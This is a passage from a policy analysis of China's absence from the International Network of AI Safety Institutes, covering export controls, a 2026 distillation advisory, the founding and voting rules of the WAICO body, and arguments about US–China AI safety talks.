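The Network did not require members to have a single, specialised institute, so lacking one would not fully explain China's absence. Kenya and Australia joined before they had an institute, and Canada and France built theirs from existing organisations, much as China did. The EU's AI Office has almost no focus on research, according to Elmgren and Guest.

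The Asia Society's roadmap describes American responsibility for frontier AI as divided too, with several agencies competing for control of evaluations. The United States still belongs to the network it helped to create. When China wanted to take part in other meetings, it sent a vice-minister to Bletchley, a vice-premier to Paris and officials to the Geneva talks with the United States. It could likewise have sent someone from CAICT or the science ministry to a technical meeting.

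Defenders of the institutional explanation can reply that a clear mandate matters more than the number of organisations that share it. When the Canadian or French coalition agrees to something, its partners know that a government has given it the job. CnAISDA has only a general assurance of official support. If its experts agreed with the British on a joint test of an unreleased Chinese model, they would still need the developer to provide the model, and neither side could be sure that the CAC or the industry ministry would accept the arrangement. This uncertainty is a serious weakness for work that involves company secrets or dangerous test data.

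The reply helps explain why CnAISDA has hosted discussions but produced little joint work. It explains China's absence from the Network less convincingly, because the Chinese government can give CnAISDA a mandate. Beijing took WAICO from a proposal to a signed founding agreement within a year, so it could probably also have named a lead ministry for CnAISDA and given it a small permanent staff. It apparently has not done so, which seems to reflect its priorities more than administrative difficulty.

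China's continued absence from the Network since CnAISDA's creation in February 2025 is weak evidence either way about whether China had been missing only a counterpart. If that had been the only obstacle, China should have been able to join once CnAISDA existed, but the Network has not added any members since its founding. India, which announced its own coalition-type institute in January 2025, is also outside.

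China may also have lacked an institution partly because it expected to be excluded. Elmgren and Guest observed in 2024 that Beijing would be embarrassed if it copied a Western model to join a Western-led group and was then refused. Officials who expected the United States to block them had little reason to hurry the rival institutes into an agreement. Zeng's slide suggests that the idea of a national network, and its name, existed two months before the San Francisco meeting. Beijing waited until Paris, where the organisers gave CnAISDA a place on the official programme.

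## The view that China was shut out

A simpler explanation is that the United States built the Network with its partners and did not invite China. If so, it hardly matters which Chinese institution could have represented the country. Supporters of this view also point to American export controls and sanctions, which have made it harder to work with Chinese laboratories. Chinese officials describe these measures as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

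### How its supporters put it

Tsinghua CISS, the centre that Fu Ying runs, set out the argument shortly before the San Francisco meeting. In its *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), the analyst Gao Longxu expected the meeting to help governments coordinate their policies, but also to divide AI governance into camps. Western countries, led by the G7, would form an inner circle that shared tests and information, while countries further out would face stricter checks before they could get the technology. Western standards would then act as a technical barrier, and other countries would have to choose between following them and developing AI independently.

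This forecast was only partly right. The Network's main joint product so far is voluntary guidance on testing, and its members include Singapore and Kenya. An inner circle did appear in 2026, but the United States was its only member, and even the British institute temporarily lost access to new American models.

Fu complained in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025) that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in May 2026 that Washington would put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". The researchers see this as a bid to write the rules for everyone. A Chinese official who agreed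 with them would have little reason to want a junior place in a network that Washington helped to design.

Some Western writers agree with at least part of this. DigiChina said China was initially "left out" of the Network, and The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) argued that American sanctions on BAAI would make it harder for countries to deal with AI's risks together. Not all Chinese commentary has been hostile. In China Daily, Li and Li (2024) called the Network one of the Seoul summit's key achievements and described China as "one notable absence" among the signatories.

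### The evidence on invitations

Elmgren and Guest wrote during the week of the San Francisco meeting that the hosts had not invited China. They pointed out that the hosts had invited Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul Statement either, so the lack of a signature did not by itself rule China out.

The American hosts left room for some contact. In September 2024, Gina Raimondo said officials were still working out which scientists might come, and she named dangers that every country should want to prevent, including the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. ABC News reported her remarks in *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, which also stated that China "isn't part of the network". Individual Chinese experts later joined some sessions. Washington therefore seems to have distinguished between talking to Chinese scientists and admitting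 the Chinese government.

The reasons for that distinction can only be inferred. The United States hosted the meeting and announced who would take the last place, so it probably opposed Chinese membership. Elmgren and Guest also mention reports that some American officials had objected even to China's presence at Bletchley, to which Britain had invited it despite considerable controversy. But no member government appears to have said publicly that it blocked China, and there is no public record of China asking to join. DigiChina heard several theories from observers and concluded that the reason for China's absence was unclear.

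### How technology controls feed the argument

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, with the stated aim of slowing Chinese military modernisation. It tightened the rules a year later, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rules covered less powerful chips, required licences for exports to more countries to stop smuggling through them, and added 13 organisations to the Entity List.

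In 2026 Washington loosened one part of this policy and tightened another. In May it reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, on condition that the US government receive a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. The Fudan researchers report that the testing condition raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. They call chips the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in talks on AI.

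On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give companies with headquarters or parent companies in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if a data centre later starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

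BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. The rule also affects Singapore, a founding member of the Network. Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries now require a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them.

These chip rules affect cooperation mostly indirectly. None of them forbids discussing safety, and testing a model usually takes far fewer than 750 chips. But the rules leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for all their work, including safety research, and make it easier for officials in Beijing to suspect that American talk of shared risks has another purpose.

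Sanctions on particular institutions are a more direct obstacle. Singer and colleagues identify only one of CnAISDA's eight founding members, BAAI, as being on the Entity List. But BAAI is also among the most internationally active of the eight, so its listing matters more than that proportion suggests.

### The Anthropic controls of June 2026

A dispute in June 2026 showed how export law could affect the testing itself. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner, even an employee in the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it suspended both models worldwide.

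*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, traces the order to reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write attack code. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

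The order applied to every foreign country, so it is poor evidence of a policy aimed at China. It matters because of the legal claim behind it. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to advice BIS had given three times between 2009 and 2014. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing the department had exceeded its powers.

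Even without such an order, test results can cause legal trouble. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) warns that pre-release evaluations involving cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons could reveal export-controlled information to the people running them. If a model answers a test question with an accurate method for making a restricted chemical, a foreign tester who reads the answer may have received controlled technical data, even though nobody intended to export anything. Whether the law applies depends on what each answer contains, which the tester cannot know in advance.

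British and Japanese testers face this risk too, but their governments are much more likely to get a licence or an exemption. A Chinese institution could expect a long wait and probably a refusal.

### The case for a small group of partners

Defenders of the Network can argue that serious testing requires more trust than exists between the United States and China. Testers often receive unreleased models with weakened safeguards, and they learn which requests produce working attack code or useful advice on weapons, knowledge that would also help an attacker. If the test questions leak, a developer can train its next model to do well on them, which makes the test worthless. Singer and colleagues add that American policymakers worry about improving Chinese capabilities with both civilian and military uses.

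CnAISDA's own proposals could worry US officials. The text it presented in Paris calls for the international community to keep "abreast of the potentially most advanced AI systems" and to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is a reasonable aim for a safety body, but most of the leading systems at the time were American, so a suspicious reader could take it as a request to look inside them.

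Trust fell further on 8 September 2026, when three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. It describes companies reaching American models through a grey market of intermediaries, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and trying to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning. The agencies advised American developers to look out for such customers and subtly degrade the answers they receive.

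The accusation matters for joint testing because a tester, much like a copier, needs permission to ask a model a very large number of questions and keep the answers. Two of the six companies, MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments do not cover copying, but American officials may now place less value on a Chinese company's signature.

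Parts of the advisory deserve caution, because the agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both models came out later. The day after the advisory, China's commerce ministry said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the charges had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a normal technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and accused the US government of using its security agencies to protect a monopoly. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said it was still willing to hold professional discussions on AI.

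Even if all the accusations are true, they concern companies, not the institutions that would represent China in a testing network. The advisory was issued in 2026, so it cannot explain the 2024 guest list, though it makes a change to that list much less likely.

Speed is another reason to keep the group small. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the Network to choose urgent work that suits the institutes' skills and that they can do better together, such as agreeing on parts of companies' safety frameworks. Even ten broadly friendly members needed about 20 months to complete their first guidance on good testing practice. If China had been a member, the others would probably have moved the sensitive work into smaller meetings, and the Network would have lost part of its purpose.

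These are strong reasons not to give Chinese institutions unreleased models or dangerous test data, but weaker reasons to avoid all technical contact. Much of the Network's guidance is about choosing tests and reporting results, and its members have already published it. Elmgren and Guest thought that CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could usefully discuss how to measure whether a model helps non-experts make biological weapons. Such a discussion need not include the most dangerous questions or answers.

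### China's own export controls

China has also begun to restrict the movement of AI technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. The additions are still a draft, but exporters have had to register any transfer of these technologies in advance since the day of the announcement. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list.

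For large models, the proposed controls cover the weights, source code, architecture and important training techniques. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
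- It ranks among the world's top ten in a recognised evaluation, on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

The third condition is vague because the ministries do not say whose rankings count, and evaluators often disagree. It is also awkward for safety testing, since a high safety score could bring a model under export control.

The ministries would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and of AI that generates and modifies malicious code. They would require licences for some AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on large models and chip design have more to do with protecting intellectual property.

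The exemptions are wide. etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API. New open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards would get almost automatic approval.

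The ministry also promised extra help with exports that WAICO members need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-writing. Beijing would therefore give members of an organisation it founded easier access. This is close to the system of inner and outer circles that Gao had expected from the West.

### A joint test under both sets of rules

If the American institute and CAICT wanted to compare how well two unreleased models, one American and one Chinese, could attack computer systems, the legal difficulties would depend on what crossed the border.

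| Step | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|
| CAICT uses the American model remotely | No standing ban, but in June 2026 Washington claimed the power to require a licence |
| CAICT sees the attack code that the American model writes | Some of it may be export-controlled information |
| The American institute uses the Chinese model remotely | Little under the Chinese draft, which leaves out remote use |
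| CAICT sends the Chinese model's weights abroad | Registration now if the model meets a threshold, and a licence once the list takes effect |
| CAICT shares AI tools that it built to find or exploit flaws | Registration now, then a licence or a ban for some tools |
| BAAI joins the project | Entity List limits on the American technology it can receive |

A more modest project would avoid most of these problems. The two institutes could each run published questions on a model with public weights, using their own machines, and compare their scores and settings. Export controls therefore explain the lack of cooperation on dangerous or unreleased systems much better than they explain the lack of any joint testing at all.

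### How much exclusion explains

Exclusion is the best explanation for China's absence when the Network began. Most of the founding governments had formed a group at Bletchley, and the hosts of the two meetings that created the Network did not invite China. Of the controls and accusations, only the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 came before the members chose one another. The later measures help explain why China has stayed outside, but not its initial absence.

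The argument is weaker for the forums that China was free to join. Chinese officials attended the ministers' session in Seoul but did not adopt its statement. Three Chinese developers signed the voluntary company pledge, so it was evidently open to Chinese companies, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent signed a domestic pledge instead. The chip controls also did not prevent China from signing the Bletchley Declaration or holding talks with the United States in Geneva.

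Beijing might have declined an invitation anyway. Chinese delegates had asked at Bletchley for an international mechanism open to every state, and adding China to a ten-member network would not have met that request.

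## The view that China prefers bodies open to every state

Chinese officials say they keep away from groups like the Network because a few rich countries should not write the rules for a technology that everyone will use. They want the United Nations to lead and every state to have an equal say, whatever its political system. They also treat access to AI for poorer countries as a goal of governance in itself. On this view, a ten-member network that the United States helped to design would be the wrong kind of body even if it invited China.

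The point about access is the least familiar in Western discussions of AI safety. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by a team at Fudan University, Yao (2026) argues that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models and also set the standards, while other countries supply data, buy the products and follow rules they had little part in writing. Governments that cannot test AI systems for safety have to rely on others' assessments, and Yao's team lists safety evaluation tools among the things poorer countries need, along with computing centres and models for less common languages.

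### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. The initiative declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. It also calls for safety measures, including testing based on levels of risk and keeping AI under human control. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

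The initiative came more than a year before the Network's first meeting, so Beijing did not invent these principles to excuse its absence. But Beijing was already complaining about exclusion, mainly over chips.

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation to build AI capacity in developing countries. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. In March, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Neither text is binding, so supporting them committed neither government to much. Still, the two governments could evidently agree on general texts about AI in a forum that included all UN members. The Chinese resolution passed less than six weeks after China had declined to adopt the ministers' statement in Seoul.

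Premier Li Qiang presented the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists the plan's principles as benefiting the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

The plan's section on safety is more practical than anything in the 2023 initiative. It calls for regular risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and different rules for different levels of risk. It also says countries should share information about threats, prepare for emergencies, and be able to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Much of this work would suit an AI safety institute. However, the plan sets no deadlines and no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and does not name a body to do the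 testing.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set up the two UN bodies that China supports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all member states can discuss it.

Concordia AI profiles the two Chinese members of the panel:

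- Song Haitao heads the AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a UN-affiliated centre for industrial AI. He has worked on Chinese standards for robots and argues for a larger role for developing countries.
- Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institution set up by the provincial government. In 2024 he signed an international declaration calling for cooperation on AI's risks. He has argued that countries should discuss the development of AI capabilities within a framework of risk.

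Concordia AI concludes that the two Chinese members of the UN's AI panel are mainly interested in applications, capacity building and institutions. This is weak evidence of Beijing's priorities, because the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed the panel's members to the General Assembly.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. Guterres proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that participants made more than 1,500 submissions beforehand (Graylin and colleagues). Most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building.

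That result supports China's claim that many governments share its concern with access. It also shows a drawback of universal forums for anyone worried about catastrophic risk, since most governments have no frontier developers to supervise and have more immediate uses for the meeting's time. The Dialogue is also unlikely to produce binding rules. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, sees no prospect of binding law from the current UN initiatives and says that no treaty on AI is under discussion.

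### How WAICO began

WAICO, China's own organisation, took shape nine days after the Dialogue closed. Li Qiang had proposed it in the same July 2025 speech in which he presented the action plan. Earlier that month, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, had issued a declaration on AI. According to Yao, they rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and wanted the UN to remain at its centre. This made the timing of Li's proposal slightly awkward, because WAICO is independent of the UN, although Chinese officials present it as a complement.

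Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. Chinese officials were still inviting countries to join in June 2026, when they published a white paper on global governance, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Before the signing ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

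Kazakhstan's reasons for joining are unusually easy to find because its government opened the decision to public comment until the day before the ceremony. According to a summary on the Russian site Mail.ru, Kazakhstan wanted access to a forum for sharing good practice, greater AI capacity and a narrower technological gap. The notice also mentions shared approaches to standards and safe development, exclusively for civilian purposes.

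The foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, along with representatives of 28 other states, and Guterres attended. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the purpose as international cooperation and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". At WAIC the next day, Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

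### Members and absentees

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 and counts Russia as an Asian state:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
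|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
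| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members by November.

The August list does not include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United States or any member of the European Union. Kenya is the only country on the list that belongs to the Network.

Many developing countries have stayed out too, among them Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening of WAIC, but Thailand is not on the list. India's absence matters most because of its size and because it hosted the 2026 AI summit. In February it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, which describes WAICO as a counterweight to that group.

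SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks too high. Recent national figures add up to about two-fifths of the world's population, and China accounts for more than 40% of the members' total.

Beijing says it wants countries outside WAICO to join. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States in an article for the *People's Daily*, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States was very unlikely to accept, since it objects even to the UN's scientific panel, so the invitation carried little risk for Beijing. No government has publicly invited China to join the Network.

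### Safety, voting and money in the founding agreement

Magliveras examines the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes, one of which is safety. Members are to address AI's risks together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. The other purposes are human-centred AI that is available to all, a fair environment for its development, and wider access to the technology. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI.

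Article 3 also lists WAICO's functions. It will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help members build capacity, and encourage open-source development. It will coordinate national strategies, governance rules and technical standards, promote global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organisations. None of these functions is specifically about testing models or preventing catastrophic harm. Members could extend the work on standards to safety testing, but the agreement does not require them to.

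A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. At least two-thirds of the members must be present. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of those present and voting. Magliveras describes no veto and no extra votes for larger states or contributors.

With 38 members, the Council would need 26 present to meet. If only 26 came and all voted, 18 votes would pass a proposal. If all 38 voted, passing a proposal would take 26 votes and blocking it would take 13. China therefore could not pass or block a decision alone. Its less formal advantages are that it founded the organisation, hosts the headquarters and has much more AI technology to offer than any other member.

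WAICO's Council will set members' contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and may take account of each country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept donations from governments, companies and individuals. The Council has to approve each donation and make sure it does not distort WAICO's aims. These decisions will matter because a Chinese AI company could in principle become a large donor to an organisation that coordinates standards for its products.

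Any state can apply to join, with no test of its values or political system. The Council must approve each application, and it may also admit non-members as observers. A member must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries about how WAICO would operate while it has so few members. With three members, two would be enough for a meeting, and a single vote could carry a decision if the other member present abstained. WAICO would then work much like an arrangement between two countries.

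China was the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement. The standing committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the agreement later that month, and the Russian foreign ministry then had to notify China, which keeps the agreement's official records, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree taking effect. No third ratification has been confirmed, so it is uncertain whether WAICO legally exists yet.

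When the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced China's ratification, he said the next step was to get the organisation working, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. In his remarks, reported by the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, he did not present safety as a separate priority.

### A study of fifteen governance instruments

In a draft dated June 2026, Guey and colleagues tried to measure how WAICO differs from 14 other AI governance instruments and institutions. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

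They read each body's public documents and scored the emphasis on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the scores go into an index of what they call normative orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2 to +3. A high score means that a text emphasises sovereignty, development and openness more than rights and safety. The researchers also scored each body on how open its membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body, and on how strongly it focuses on closing the global gap in AI. In a separate score, a body gets one point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

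| Instrument or body | Orientation | Breadth of membership (0–1) | Development focus (0–2) | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| The Network | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
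| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

WAICO and the Network differ widely on both main measures. Guey and colleagues classify the Network as a body that admits members based on shared values. They conclude that WAICO fills a gap, because no existing multilateral body combines universal membership, without a test of values, with an agenda centred on development. They think it will probably work as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums.

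The scores call for more caution than this conclusion suggests, because the index subtracts safety from development, as if a body could have more of one only by having less of the other. A text that gave full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none to rights, would score 3 − 1 = +2. A text that covered only sovereignty and development would also score +2. WAICO's total could therefore reflect a strong emphasis on safety or none at all.

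Whether the position is empty also depends on where the researchers draw the line. They place UNESCO's recommendation, which has universal membership and scores +1.0, near the centre, but they count the Network, which scores −1.0, in the group on the side of rights and safety.

The method also measures what documents emphasise, which may differ from what the organisations do. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently, and they have not yet formally tested whether separate coders would agree. They scored several of the organisations from negotiated legal texts, but scored WAICO from a founding statement before its agreement existed. Such early statements tend to be broad and generous.

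WAICO got one point out of five for formal structure in the study's June assessment, before the agreement was signed. The agreement provides for a secretariat, contributions, voting rules and a membership procedure, so on paper WAICO would now score at least four, more than the Network.

The researchers also correctly predicted that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries and that its agreement would set no political conditions for entry. They expected WAICO to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group launched in 2020 by mostly advanced economies. That was broadly right, though Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both.

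### Influence or a seat at the table

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence that involves little safety work. SESEC says China spent years trying to build an alternative to existing rules, and that WAICO is the result. It compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Most members have limited technology of their own, so SESEC thinks they may adopt Chinese standards by default. Graylin describes a similar argument, that China is using WAICO to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. The commerce ministry's promise of easier AI exports to WAICO members gives this argument some support.

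Yao's team presents Malaysia, one of the founding members, as the first country in Southeast Asia with a complete AI system under national control. But the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs its infrastructure on Chinese AI chips and DeepSeek's models, and a national laboratory has adapted models from Z.ai. Malaysia gains independence from American suppliers. Because the models are open-weight, it could keep using them if relations with China worsened, though replacing the chips would be harder.

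WAICO's lack of safety content is a stronger criticism than China's pursuit of influence, since governments that found international organisations normally seek influence. SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as building capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's work. China is also the only member with leading frontier developers, so WAICO could not arrange tests of most of the world's strongest models even if its members wanted to.

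WAICO's defenders reply that existing bodies left most countries without a voice. The state newspaper Economic Daily argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. Guterres similarly said at WAIC that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Even counting every member of the European Union, the Network represents only 35 of the UN's 193 member states, though a pathogen or cyberattack created with an AI model could also harm people in the others.

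This is a good argument for a wider forum, but it does not fully answer the criticism. Joining WAICO gives a government a say in a new organisation, but no say over the tests that American and British officials run and no information about the models they examine. WAICO would come closer to making up for this if it trained members to evaluate AI systems themselves, as Yao's team recommends.

Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions, but he also thinks much of WAICO's agenda matches what the UN wants to do for developing countries. He wants other governments to consider observer status and help with technical standards for evaluation. Several people he met in Shanghai told him, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. These were private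 remarks, but they suggest that some Chinese specialists can imagine a universal body that does more than share technology.

### The restricted groups that China joins

China presumably does not object to restricted membership on principle, since it belongs to exclusive groups. It is a member of BRICS and of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security and economic group, and the existing members of each decide whom to admit. Guey and colleagues classify the BRICS statement on AI as the work of a club. China also has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council, which is hard to reconcile with an equal say for every state, and it attended the Bletchley summit, where Britain chose the guests.

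China seems to want universal membership most when its rivals would otherwise write the rules, and to accept a smaller group when it leads or at least has a full seat. Many governments behave this way. The principle of universal membership still helps explain where China puts its effort, because a government that wants support from developing countries gains more from founding WAICO than from becoming the eleventh member of the Network. The principle also makes it less likely that Beijing would ever have asked to join the Network.

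The principle explains less about the ministers' meeting in Seoul. China attended but did not adopt the statement, while Indonesia, which later helped to found WAICO, did. A country can also belong to an open body and still work with a smaller one on technical questions. Kenya already belongs to both WAICO and the Network, and CnAISDA's proposals in Paris allowed a role for both the UN and the AI safety institutes.

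## The view that China's engagement is tactical

Some former American officials think the choice of forum matters less than what Beijing hopes to gain from it. They believe China joins safety talks to be seen as an equal of the United States, learn about American work and seek relief from chip controls, and that it will accept real limits on its own AI only under pressure. The talks between the two governments are a good test of this argument because Washington wanted China to take part and Chinese officials did.

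### The sceptics' case

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which Chris McGuire wrote shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He accepts that the countries share an interest in preventing some disasters, since a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon could threaten both. But he thinks Beijing worries much more about falling behind. He put China about eight months behind the United States in AI, close enough for Chinese leaders to believe they can catch up. He argues that a government in that position will see a safety agreement mainly as something that would slow its own progress, and a safety dialogue mainly as a way to get American technology.

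His second argument comes from nuclear diplomacy. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire thinks China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of that crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, after years of fruitless negotiation.

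McGuire would therefore tighten export controls until the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months. He expects Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a serious threat and want to negotiate limits on it, even if they had to give something up. In the meantime, he would allow talks only about safety, not export controls.

The alternative he most wants to rule out is a deal that analysts call "chips for safety", in which the United States would loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment is more hopeful about the talks, but he also rejects such a deal in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). The problem is that China could use the chips at once, while the United States would hold a promise that it could not easily check. The argument for the deal is that Beijing has asked for chips, so nothing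 else Washington could offer is likely to get as much in return. But if China adopted safety measures only to get chips, it would have little reason to keep them once the chips arrived.

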